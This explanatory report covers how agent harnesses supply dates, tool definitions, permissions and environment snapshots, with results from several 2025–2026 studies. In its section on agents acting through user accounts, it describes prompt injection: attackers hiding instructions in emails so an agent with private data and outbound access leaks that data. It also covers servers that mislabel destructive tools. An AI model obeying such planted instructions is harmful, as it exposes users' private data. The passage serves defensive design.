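A model has no built-in clock, so without a date in the prompt, it guesses the year from its training data. It usually names a year near the end of that data, which may be over by the time people use the model. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that open models trained to follow instructions gave answers within a year of their training cutoffs.

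A model's guess at the current date can also be earlier than the end of its own training data. In a 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, Willison described asking Nano Banana, an image model from Google, about the main events of December 2024. In its reply, that month was still in the future, although the model's documented cutoff was June 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. Van Adrichem's team also asked small models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Models trained only to predict text gave the current answer 4% of the time and an outdated one 81% of the time.

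Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks an agent to move a project to the latest release of a charting library. Version 5 came out in the spring of 2026, but the model's training data ends in mid-2025 and the prompt gives no date. The agent searches for the library's name plus "latest version 2025". The search engine matches the year and returns articles from 2025, which name version 4 as the newest. The agent installs version 4, the project's tests pass, and the agent wrongly reports that everything is up to date.

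This mistake is hard to notice because a search with the wrong year returns plausible results that fit the agent's assumption, whereas a missing program produces an error message. A line giving the date would probably have changed the search. The agent could also have used the package manager, the program that installs libraries, to look up the newest version, which would have given the right answer whatever year the agent assumed.

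Evidence of the true date does not always convince a model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in November 2025 that a model would not accept that it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it.

### Dates, cutoffs and news in the prompt

The simplest remedy is a line in the prompt that gives the date, which the harness fills in from a clock. This line was the second sentence of the Claude 4 chat prompt of May 2025, which Willison reproduced. The prompts Anthropic published in 2026 put the date in a paragraph about the training cutoff instead. In them, Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would when talking to someone from the current date.

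Anthropic has also changed its introduction to these prompts. In April 2026 the introduction gave the current date as its example of the up-to-date information that a prompt provides. The newer version mentions current models and products instead. Only the wording appears to have changed, not how Anthropic supplies the date, because the prompt it published for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 still has a slot for the date.

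The live app may give the date twice. elvec1o, in *Claude Opus 4.7*, compares unofficial copies of the live prompt, which have a separate date line near the top. In the later copy, that line is "Friday, April 17, 2026". Because it gives only the day, it changes once every 24 hours and can sit at the top without much harm to caching.

A model needs both the current date and its training cutoff to work out how much it has missed. The Fable 5.1 prompt gives the end of June 2026 as the model's "reliable" cutoff, so on December 5 the model can work out that its knowledge is about five months old. The prompt also instructs it not to confirm or deny later events that it can't check, and to suggest a web search.

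A model's reliable cutoff can be earlier than the end of its training data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt gives a reliable cutoff of the end of May 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data. The earlier date is more useful to a model deciding whether to search, because the training data covers the final months thinly.

Anthropic has also written some news into the prompts. The Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026 stated that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and was the current president. He took office four months before the model's reliable cutoff, so the model should have known this. Willison explains that without the line, the model would deny that Trump was president, because it had also learned about his false claim to have won in 2020.

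The line was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April, which Willison attributes to that model's newer cutoff of January 2026. However, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published only 12 days after the one for Opus 4.6, already lacked it. Sonnet 4.6's cutoff was August 2025, so a couple of extra months of data may have been enough to make the line unnecessary.

In July, Anthropic added a notice to the Opus 5 prompt about events that the model could not have learned about in training. The company had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12 because of US export controls, then restored it on July 1. According to the prompt, Claude knows about this "only from this notice" and should confirm it if asked. Without the notice, the model could not have confirmed or denied the suspension if a user mentioned it.

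Anthropic also updates the prompts of older models. A later prompt for Opus 4.7, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the newest models and describes Opus 4.7 as part of an earlier generation.

### The stated year and the implied year

A date line should change a model's answer when someone asks what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two measurements to test whether it also changes other behaviour that depends on the year.

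A model's stated year is the average of its answers to ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The implied year comes from the model's choice of verb tense. The researchers gave the model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" treat 1960 as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. They repeated this for each year in a range and took the first year for which the past forms were less likely than the others:

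implied year = the smallest y for which P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

This test never mentions today's date, so it measures what the model takes for granted.

A model acquires the two years at different points in training. Across 13 models trained only to predict text, the implied year missed the training cutoff by an average of ten months. The implied year seems to come from the tenses in the training text. The researchers counted how often each tense appeared with each year in the data for OLMo2, a family of open models, and the counts alone pointed to 2023 or 2024, the same years the models implied.

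The year a model states becomes consistent during fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on example requests and answers. Before fine-tuning, the smallest OLMo2 model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely from one request to the next. Afterwards, it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning examples, it gave 2223 instead.

They then put "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each of the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The table shows how often each measure matched the target year exactly for some of the models.

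| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo2-1B, fine-tuned with a year in the prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The study's main result, 94.6% for the stated year against 1.7% for the implied year, is for a model with only one billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned with the line "The current year is 2023" in its prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the same model gave the right year only about half the time and was off by almost seven years on average. Training can therefore greatly affect how well a model uses a date line. Larger models were not always better, as the two Gemma models show.

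The 1.7% is less bad than it looks, because most of the 351 targets were far from the present, while a deployed agent usually needs to move forward by only a year or two. The small model's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so it could have matched at most 12 targets, or 3.4%. Results for a few nearby targets were erratic. A prompt giving 2029 produced an implied year of 2029, but one giving 2017 produced 2020, and one giving 2041 produced 2024.

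No method reliably changed both the stated year and the implied year, and some worked only over a limited range. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years always moved the stated year to within a year of the target, but it moved the implied year all the way in only one of eight attempts. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the implied year within six years of the target every time but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

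When a prompt updates a fact, the model can repeat the new fact and reason from it if it comes up, but it may keep habits it learned in training alongside the old one. For example, an agent could correctly report that it is December 2026 and still describe a conference from that spring as upcoming.

It is unclear how much this affects an agent's work. The study measured only the next word after a short phrase, not performance on searches, coding or any other task, so it can't show whether a date line would have prevented the mistake with the charting library. It also used small, open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The best commercial models may do better, because companies that put the date in every prompt have good reason to train their models to use it.

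### Time that passes during a conversation

A date line written at the start of a session can go out of date. People leave sessions open overnight or return to them after a week, with the results of earlier tool calls still in the agent's context window. If an agent looked up a train's delay at nine o'clock and the user asks about it again at noon, the agent should check again, but it doesn't need to repeat a lookup of the Earth's radius.

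*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of this judgement with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that the earlier result might answer. The researchers wrote examples by hand for each scenario, had GPT-4o generate more, and filtered the results with another model and by human inspection.

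Each conversation has three versions, which differ in how long the user waits before the last question. The waits depend on how fast the information changes. For stock prices, they are typically three seconds, three minutes or three hours. For an airline's baggage rules, they are three minutes, three days or three months.

For each of the 5,592 versions, at least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or use the tool again, and they could mark their choice as uncertain. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 versions on which the judges were confident and largely agreed. The judges wanted the agent to use the tool again in 1,112 of these and to answer directly in 1,904. The test therefore covers cases that people find fairly easy and leaves out nearly half of the versions, where the right decision was less clear.

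Plain accuracy would be misleading here. An agent that never checked again would agree with people 63% of the time, because direct answers are more common. The researchers instead used a balanced score, which averages the agent's success on the two kinds of case:

score = ½ × [TP ÷ (TP + FN) + TN ÷ (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of cases where people wanted a check and the agent made one, and FN is the number where they wanted a check and it didn't make one. TN is the number where people wanted a direct answer and the agent didn't check, and FP is the number where they wanted a direct answer and it checked anyway. An agent that always checks, or never does, scores 50%. An agent that checks in 70% of the cases where people wanted a check, and in 40% of those where they wanted a direct answer, scores 65%.

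Without timestamps, the 18 models had no way to tell how long the user had waited, so they scored close to chance, and the best only just passed 55%. When Cheng and colleagues added the date and time to every message, some OpenAI models and larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none scored above 65%.

Most models used tools more often in both kinds of case when given the timestamps, but they did not get much better at judging when to use them. They also checked more often in longer conversations than in shorter ones with similar waits. The models may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

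When the researchers also stated the elapsed time outright, for example "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few gained between one and four percentage points, so subtracting timestamps was not the main difficulty. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models suggests that they rarely used the time information they had when making a decision. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any general word about time, such as "date" or "hour".

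A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with rules and examples of when to check substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most of the other models.

Targeted training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models, each with at most eight billion parameters, on pairs of responses, one that matched people's preference and one that did not. They gave more weight to cases where the judges agreed strongly. All five models improved greatly on 26 scenarios not seen in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of which facts go out of date. This gives developers a reason to train models to use information about their situation, as well as to supply them with it.

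The low scores may not apply to current agents. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and o3 and o4-mini already responded well to detailed instructions. The score also measures agreement with human judges' preferences, not the harm done by mistakes. An unnecessary check may take a second and cost a fraction of a cent, while an outdated price could lead to a bad trade. A developer might reasonably prefer an agent that checks more often than the judges wanted.

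A harness can keep the time current without much expense by attaching a timestamp to each new message, which leaves the earlier text unchanged so the cache still works. Anthropic is also testing system messages that apply to a single turn, then stay in the history without using tokens or invalidating the cache. Its description covers reminders in general and does not mention clocks, but a developer could use these messages to give the time. The model would no longer see earlier timestamps, so the developer would have to include the elapsed time in each message as well as the current time.

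## Tools and permissions

An agent without the date in its prompt can run a command to get it, but only if the harness has given it a tool for running commands. An agent's tools therefore limit what it can do. A separate description of its permissions specifies which actions will go through and which need a person's approval.

### From a definition to a call

The blanks that a model fills in when it calls a tool are known as parameters. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page for developers, uses a weather tool as its example:

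| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` | The model writes it to choose the tool |
| Description | "Get the weather at a specific location" | Helps the model judge when the tool fits |
| Parameter `location` | Text, required | The place to look up |
| Parameter `unit` | `celsius` or `fahrenheit`, optional | The temperature scale |

Anthropic's API inserts the definitions into the system prompt, ahead of the developer's own text, according to the template in Anthropic's *Define tools*. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs the tool's name and these values:

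`{"location": "San Francisco", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`

Neither the user nor the definition called for Fahrenheit. The model presumably chose it because the city is in the United States, so a French tourist who asked the same question might get an unfamiliar unit. One more sentence in the description could prevent this. Developers can also turn on a strict mode that forces every call to fit the definition, which would rule out `kelvin` as the unit but not a call for the wrong city.

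### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an outside service describe its tools to an agent. The service's owner or a volunteer writes a program called an MCP server, and the harness connects to it.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a user's request for Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025 through the system. The harness gets the list of tools from a financial-data server and gives it to the model along with the question. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in Apple's stock symbol and the type of statement. The harness sends this call to the server, which returns the statements, and the model reads the answer from them.

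The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server vary its tool list according to the credentials sent with the request, so a user with limited rights may get a shorter list. It also recommends listing the tools in a consistent order, which helps with prompt caching. Since the July 2026 revision, every request carries the client software's name and version, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post from that month. The post's example request does not name the model. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* points out that a server offers every client the same tools, although models differ in how well they handle long lists and in how they respond to common ways of writing prompts.

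### What a better description is worth

If the harness leaves a tool out of the prompt, the model doesn't know the tool's name or parameters and normally can't call it. Removing a definition therefore takes away the ability to act as well as the information. An agent with no access to a user's calendar will fail every task that requires reading it, but those failures don't show how much the information itself helps. To measure that, researchers have to keep the tools the same and change only the descriptions.

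Anthropic advises developers to write extremely detailed tool descriptions, which it calls by far the most important factor in how well tools work. The experiments partly support this advice.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model to rewrite the descriptions of tools that connect to public web services. They kept each tool's parameters fixed and tested the new descriptions on 764 requests, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Success rose from 33.5% to 44.6% on requests that needed several tools, and from 59.2% to 60.7% on requests that needed only one.

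In one example, a tool finds the year a scientific work was published. An agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, and the call failed. When the tool's description specified the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call succeeded.

Small improvements add up over several steps. An agent that gets each of three independent steps right 70% of the time completes 34% of tasks, while one that gets each right 76% of the time completes 44%. That can't be the whole explanation, because success on single-step requests hardly changed. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to their training examples, which needed three tools on average. A simpler method, prompting a model to rewrite each description according to general guidelines, reached 41.5% on the longer requests and 61.6% on the single-step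 ones, so most of the benefit did not require special training.

Newer models gained less on a different test, up to 1.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because both the test and the models changed, these results don't show that better models need descriptions less.

Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers and judged that 97% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear. They had AI models write fuller descriptions for the tools in a set of 231 tasks, then tested four models as agents. Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject. The median number of steps rose by 67%.

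The increase in steps is less certain than it looks, because for three of the four models Hasan and colleagues took the results with the original descriptions from an earlier study. They ran both versions themselves only for the fourth, Qwen3-Next-80B, which received a shortened form of the new descriptions because its context window was small. With these, it completed 49 tasks instead of 36 and averaged 7.0 steps instead of 9.5. Concise descriptions may therefore help without making the agent take more steps.

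There may be no single best way to describe a tool. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of tool documentation into 17 fields, such as usage examples, default values and restrictions on when to call the tool. They then added or removed one field at a time for 26 office tools, such as email and calendar functions. On average, a single change moved the success rate up or down by 6.34 percentage points. For 12 of the 17 fields, the direction depended on whether the agent ran on GPT-4o, GLM-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, removing the label that marks a parameter as optional lowered the success rate for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Haiku.

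Lu and colleagues report repeated runs for their later experiments but not for this one, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. If the differences are real, they are a problem for MCP, where a server's developer writes the same description for all models.

Lu's team also built a system that revises the descriptions based on an agent's failures. It nearly doubled the success rate on average while making each description only 24% longer. The final test used new requests but the same tools, and the system had been given the correct answers to many similar requests. A developer with fixed tools and a good set of test cases might get similar results, but someone who publishes a public server usually has neither a fixed model nor such test cases.

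Descriptions matter less when they are already good and there are few tools to choose from. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) studied a Microsoft agent that passes requests in office group chats to nine skills, such as web search and scheduling. The researchers replaced one skill's hand-tuned description at a time with a machine-written one. The agent's F1 score, which falls when it picks a wrong skill or misses a right one, averaged 79.2 with the new descriptions and 79.4 with the old. The benefit was less labour, since tuning one description took 3.8 minutes by machine and 120 minutes by hand.

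The same method added 4.45 points when the agent had to find the right tool among about 16,000, but less than one point when it chose from a fixed group of 3 to 15. In the large collection, a search program used the descriptions to pick 20 candidates for the agent, so a poor description could keep the right tool off that list. The original descriptions there were also rough notes for programmers, which left more room for improvement.

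When competing tools are equally good, a better description can also benefit a tool's owner without helping the user. In an experiment with servers that did the same job, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that agents chose a well-described one 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%.

### The cost of listing too many tools

Anthropic estimates that the tool definitions for five common workplace services take up about 55,000 tokens. *ComplexMCP* (2026) notes that an agent's initial prompt is billed 12 times if the agent makes 11 rounds of tool calls. At the prices used earlier, the definitions would cost $3.30 over such a task without caching, or about 58 cents with it.

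*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that the definitions of all PayPal's tools took up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window. They would fill only 14% of the million-token windows of current Claude models, but the model would still have to pick the right tool from a very long list.

Long tool lists also lead to mistakes and delays. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, became about ten percentage points less accurate at finding the right tool when the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that with 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. As the tool definitions took up more of the context, the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. According to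 Anthropic, Claude's choices become significantly worse at 30 to 50 tools.

Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found that most had four tools or fewer, while the largest had 256. Similar names add to the confusion. The survey found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". Some harnesses, including Claude Code, add a prefix to each tool's name to distinguish them.

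Anthropic addresses this by letting the agent search for tools. The harness first gives the model a search tool and a few frequently used tools. When the model searches for another tool, the API adds the definitions of the three to five best matches to the conversation. This typically cuts the tokens spent on definitions by more than 85%. The definitions appear late in the conversation, so the earlier text stays in the cache.

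An agent that doesn't have the full list of tools may not realise that a suitable one exists, and then it has no reason to search. Anthropic therefore suggests listing the categories of tools in the system prompt. Telling the agent that it can search for calendar, payment and customer-support tools takes perhaps 20 tokens.

### Codex's sandbox and approval policy

Codex's main tool can run almost any command, so OpenAI restricts it with two settings, described in *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox sets what commands can do, such as which files they can change and whether they can use the network, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

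In Codex's default sandbox, commands can write only to the current folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Parts of the current folder are read-only, including the place where git keeps the project's history. To download a charting library, for example, the agent needs network access, so Codex asks the user first. If the approval policy is "never", Codex doesn't ask and the download fails.

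| Sandbox | Approval policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | The agent reads files and asks before making edits or running commands |
| Read-only | Never | The agent can only read files |
| Workspace write (default) | On request | The agent edits and runs commands in the folder, and asks before going further |
| Full access | Never | No sandbox and no questions, which OpenAI advises against |

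Users can have a second AI agent review Codex's requests for approval. The reviewer looks for signs of leaked data, destructive actions, and attempts to find passwords. If the review fails or takes too long, Codex does not carry out the action.

The network setting covers only the commands the agent runs. Web search is a separate tool, which by default returns pages from an index OpenAI maintains, not from live sites. An agent whose commands have no network access might therefore still be able to look up the newest version number of the charting library, although it couldn't download it. An agent told only "no network access" might overlook this option.

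### The permissions message

An early change to Codex's code, *[prompts] Add &lt;environment_context&gt; (#1869)*, put the permissions in the same message as the current folder. The message had the user role and gave the approval policy, the sandbox setting, and whether network access was "enabled" or "restricted".

In January 2026, OpenAI changed the code to generate a single developer message about permissions from both settings. Codex sends this message at the start of the session and again whenever either setting changes, according to the description of the change in *Agent IDE*. Without the updated message, an agent would keep trying to edit files after the user had switched it to read-only. Because the code generates the text from the settings, nobody has to update it by hand.

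The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to each command, and the harness applies the approval policy by holding an action until it has an answer. Both would work the same way if OpenAI deleted the message, but the agent would have to learn the limits from failed commands and refusals. Telling the agent in a prompt not to use the network while the sandbox allows it is a much weaker protection, because it depends on the model following the instruction every time.

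Outside tools can carry labels, which a harness may or may not act on. In MCP, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. A Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026 stresses that these labels are hints. A dishonest server could mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it, so anyone who needs a guarantee should use a sandbox or network controls. Under the standard, a tool with no labels should be treated as risky in all these respects, but not every harness follows this strictly.

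Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool labelled destructive. The harness enforces this step, but relies on the tool's author to label the tool correctly.

### When the message is wrong

Suppose an agent is told in its prompt that it has no network access when it does. Someone might have written the line in a context file months ago, before the user turned the network on. The agent has to run the project's tests, one of which sends a confirmation email to every customer in a database. The agent assumes no email can leave the computer, so it treats the tests as harmless and runs them all, and the customers get the emails.

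If the agent needs the charting library, it may also waste effort writing its own drawing code, or tell the user that the job is impossible. It gets no error message to correct it, because it never tries the download.

An agent could be told that it has network access when it doesn't. This could have happened with the early Codex code, which described the network as "enabled" whenever the user chose full access. OpenAI recommends full access in some cases where Codex runs inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own restrictions. If a firewall around the container blocked the network, the description would be wrong. When OpenAI rewrote the permissions message in January, it planned to add a setting that would let users replace the text for custom sandboxes.

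In this case, the agent tries to download the library and waits until the attempt times out. It may try again or check whether the website is down. Late in a long task, each extra step costs about 1.5 cents at the prices used earlier and adds waiting time. After a few failures, a capable agent will probably work out that the network is blocked. There is a small risk that it misreads the error and changes correct settings, but the firewall still blocks all outside contact.

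Wrongly telling an agent that it has network access mostly wastes effort, while wrongly telling it that it has none can also create risk. A developer who isn't sure whether the network is blocked should say so in the prompt or not mention network access.

This follows from how the parts work, but OpenAI's code changes include no measurements to check it against. The early version's tests check only that Codex sends the message in the right place, so they don't show whether the agent works better with it. An agent can also inspect its computer, and one quick network test might correct either mistake.

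### Agents that act through a user's accounts

A sandbox on one computer offers little protection when an agent works through a user's online accounts, because the agent acts on other companies' servers and in the user's name. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A programmer can use git to restore a file the agent has spoiled, but a user can't take back an email that someone has read.

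An outside service can enforce its own limits. If a user grants an agent read-only access to a calendar, the service can reject any attempt to add an event, regardless of the prompt. An MCP server can also omit the tool for adding events from the list it sends, so the agent doesn't waste a step trying to use it.

An agent's access to a service can depend on how it connects. Microsoft describes an agent that can use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, through a web browser, the command line or an MCP server. Being logged in through the MCP server doesn't log the agent in through the browser. The statement "you have access to GitHub" in a prompt could therefore be true for only one of these routes.

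The danger of a tool also depends on what else the agent can do. The MCP post from March uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of reading private data, receiving text from strangers and being able to send information out. An attacker could hide instructions in that text to make the agent send out the private data. An email account can provide all three abilities, since the inbox is private, anyone can write to it and the agent can reply.

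Models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a message. A line in the prompt telling the agent to ignore planted instructions may help but isn't a guarantee. A harness that holds every outgoing message until the user approves it gives stronger protection, provided the user reads the messages. Codex can ask for approval when a connected app's tool declares that it has side effects.

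The agent still does better work if it knows about these limits. If it knows that every purchase needs approval, for example, it can put the week's shopping into one order and ask once.

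## The computer: files, installed software and network

A permissions message describes what an agent may do on a computer, but not what is on it. An agent that may run any Python program still has to find out whether Python is installed. The harness can gather such facts before the first step and put them in the prompt as an environment snapshot, or the agent can run commands and read the output.

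A snapshot covers only what the harness's programmers thought to include, but the agent can run commands to see almost anything it has permission to read.

### What a snapshot contains

Codex gives its agent the current folder and the shell, and Claude Code adds the operating system and the state of the git repository. Harnesses for agents that work on unfamiliar computers often include more. The one that Lee and colleagues tested on TerminalBench-2 lists the current folder, up to 20 entries from the benchmark's main folder, the versions of any common programming languages, the package managers and the available memory. A snapshot that combined all these items might look like this:

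```
Working directory: /app
Contents: scene.txt, reference.png, notes.md
Operating system: Ubuntu 24.04    Shell: bash
Git repository: no
Languages: Python 3.12.3, GCC 13.2.0 (no Node, Java, Rust or Go)
Package managers: pip, apt-get
Available memory: 3.8 GB
```

The agent could get each of these facts with a short command.

| Fact | Command | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Folder and files | `pwd`, `ls` | Where to find the input and save the result |
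| Operating system | `uname -a` | Which commands and options will work |
| Shell | `echo $SHELL` | How to write scripts |
| Repository status | `git status` | Whether there is unfinished work the agent could overwrite |
| Languages | `python3 --version` and similar | Which language to use for the solution |
| Package managers | `which pip apt-get` | How to install missing software |
| Memory | `free -h` | Whether a large file can be loaded all at once |

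The harness in Lee and colleagues' experiment combines several such commands into one and runs it before first calling the model. If the command takes more than 15 seconds or fails, the agent starts without a snapshot. The addition is about 80 lines of code.

A snapshot can mislead an agent even if every line was true when the harness wrote it. If the folder holds 300 files and the list stops at 20, the agent may conclude that an unlisted file doesn't exist. If the harness never checks for a language, such as Julia, the agent may assume it isn't installed. The snapshot also goes out of date as soon as the agent installs something, although the conversation will then include a record of the installation. The harness must also gather the facts where the agent's commands will run. If it describes the user's laptop but the commands run inside a container, much of the snapshot will be wrong.

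Including a snapshot saves little money. At the prices used earlier, a 200-token snapshot costs about 0.6 cents over a 50-step task. If the agent instead spends three steps looking around, it adds 600 tokens of commands and output to the conversation. Keeping that text costs about 1.8 cents, and reading a 5,000-token prompt three more times costs about 0.8 cents. The snapshot saves roughly two cents, so the main reason to include one would be that the agent finishes sooner or succeeds more often.

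### How an automatic search arrived at a snapshot

Lee and colleagues developed Meta-Harness (March 2026) to write harnesses automatically, not to study snapshots. In each round, a programming agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes a new one. The system tests the new harness on benchmark tasks and saves the results for the next round.

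On TerminalBench-2, the baseline was Terminus-KIRA, an existing human-written harness that scored 64.4% in the search. The first six attempts all scored lower.

In the first two rounds, the programming agent repaired the code and also changed the prompt to tell the working agent to clean up after itself. The scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. After reading the logs, the programming agent blamed the clean-up instruction for leading the working agent to delete things the task still needed. In the third round, it kept two of the repairs but restored the old prompt, and the score recovered to 63.3%. The fourth round changed how the harness confirms that a task is finished, the fifth tried a milder clean-up instruction, and the sixth made the harness wait for new terminal output before calling the model again. None of these reached 64.4%.

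In the seventh round, the programming agent added a snapshot without changing the existing instructions or control steps. This became the best version of the ten-round run. The programming agent had noted in its log that this "purely additive" change could save steps on tasks that depend on particular software, with little risk to tasks the working agent could already do.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from another automatic search, this time on simulated smartphone tasks. Changes to the harness's instructions and other guiding text broke 17% of the tasks that had previously succeeded, while changes to its code broke 8%. Both kinds of change fixed a little over half of the failures. A snapshot falls between the two kinds because it is code that adds text to the prompt, but that text contains facts and no new instructions for the agent to misapply.

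### How much the snapshot helped

The final harness is Terminus-KIRA with the snapshot as its main change, so comparing the two comes fairly close to an ablation. Lee and colleagues report these success rates on the 89 tasks:

| Model | Terminus-KIRA | Final harness | Gain in points | Gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 1.7 | about 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% | 3.9 | about 3.5 |

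The new harness raised success rates on seven tasks, with the largest gains on one about assembling proteins and one about path tracing, a method of drawing realistic images by following rays of light. All seven needed specialised software that an agent couldn't assume was installed, such as bioinformatics libraries, chess engines or cryptographic tools. Lee and colleagues estimate that agents typically spend their first two to four steps finding out what is available, and that the snapshot makes these steps unnecessary. The programming agent had predicted that it would save three to five steps. Both figures are estimates, because the reported results are success rates, not step counts.

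The gains fell on tasks with unusual software, which fits the explanation well and would not be expected from luck alone. But a reader who already knows which tasks improved can often find something they have in common, and many TerminalBench-2 tasks need special tools of some kind.

The size of the gain is much less certain. The Terminus-KIRA scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from runs alongside the new harness. Within the search, Terminus-KIRA scored ten points lower than on the leaderboard, so the conditions must have differed. That difference is much larger than the gain attributed to the snapshot.

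Chance may also explain part of these gains. *CoTrace* (2026), a project that alternates between training small models and improving their harness, estimates that the result of a single evaluation varies by about two tasks out of 102, and reports one difference of five. If TerminalBench-2 scores vary by a similar amount, the gain with Opus 4.6 is within the normal range of variation, and the gain with Haiku 4.5 is only somewhat outside it.

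Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the new harness for text copied from particular tasks. But picking the best of several versions favours lucky ones. If ten harnesses are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two tasks, the best will score about three tasks above the average. Fresh runs for the final score would remove that luck, but the harness could still be overfitted to these particular tasks. A snapshot has less room to overfit than detailed instructions, because it contains no advice on how to solve anything.

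Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the general case against such tests in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They compared a different search method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with letting the agent try each task five times. With access to each task's tests, the searched harness averaged 69.7% across three models, against 67.6% for the original harness. Five independent attempts with the original harness reached 82.0% when the tests were used to pick out a correct one. Much of what a search appears to gain may therefore come from repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues did not test a snapshot separately, so this result doesn't count against snapshots in particular.

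All these scores are dated. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, in some cases because outside software that a task relied on had changed. On the repaired version, Wang and colleagues' starting harness scored 69.9% with Opus 4.6 and 75.3% with GPT-5.4 on a single attempt. GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, solved 93.3% when it had five attempts and learned the test result after each. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Stronger models probably leave fewer failures for a snapshot to prevent.

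### Similar additions in other harnesses

In August 2026, Park and colleagues' search produced a narrower snapshot. Before the agent starts, the harness runs `pip list`, which prints the names of all installed Python packages, and leaves the output on the screen. The search added this step because agents often wrote their own fragile code when a well-tested library was already installed.

For example, an agent may be asked to write a program that removes dangerous scripts from web pages. It can use regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, but web pages vary so much that these will miss some scripts. BeautifulSoup, a Python library that breaks a page into its parts, is safer. An agent that sees BeautifulSoup in the list of installed packages can use it from the start.

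The improved harness solved 20 of 40 final test tasks, and the harness the search started from solved 16. The search had never used these tasks, which makes this a cleaner test than Lee and colleagues'. But Park and colleagues list seven other changes in the same harness, including a rule to test programs on new inputs and a higher limit on how much output the agent can read. They did not test the package list alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

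They also reran Lee and colleagues' search method on the same split of tasks. The resulting harness scored 43.3% on the 40 unseen tasks, only about one task more than the starting harness, and its score varied considerably between runs. This new search didn't test the published snapshot, but it is another reason to expect smaller gains on unseen tasks.

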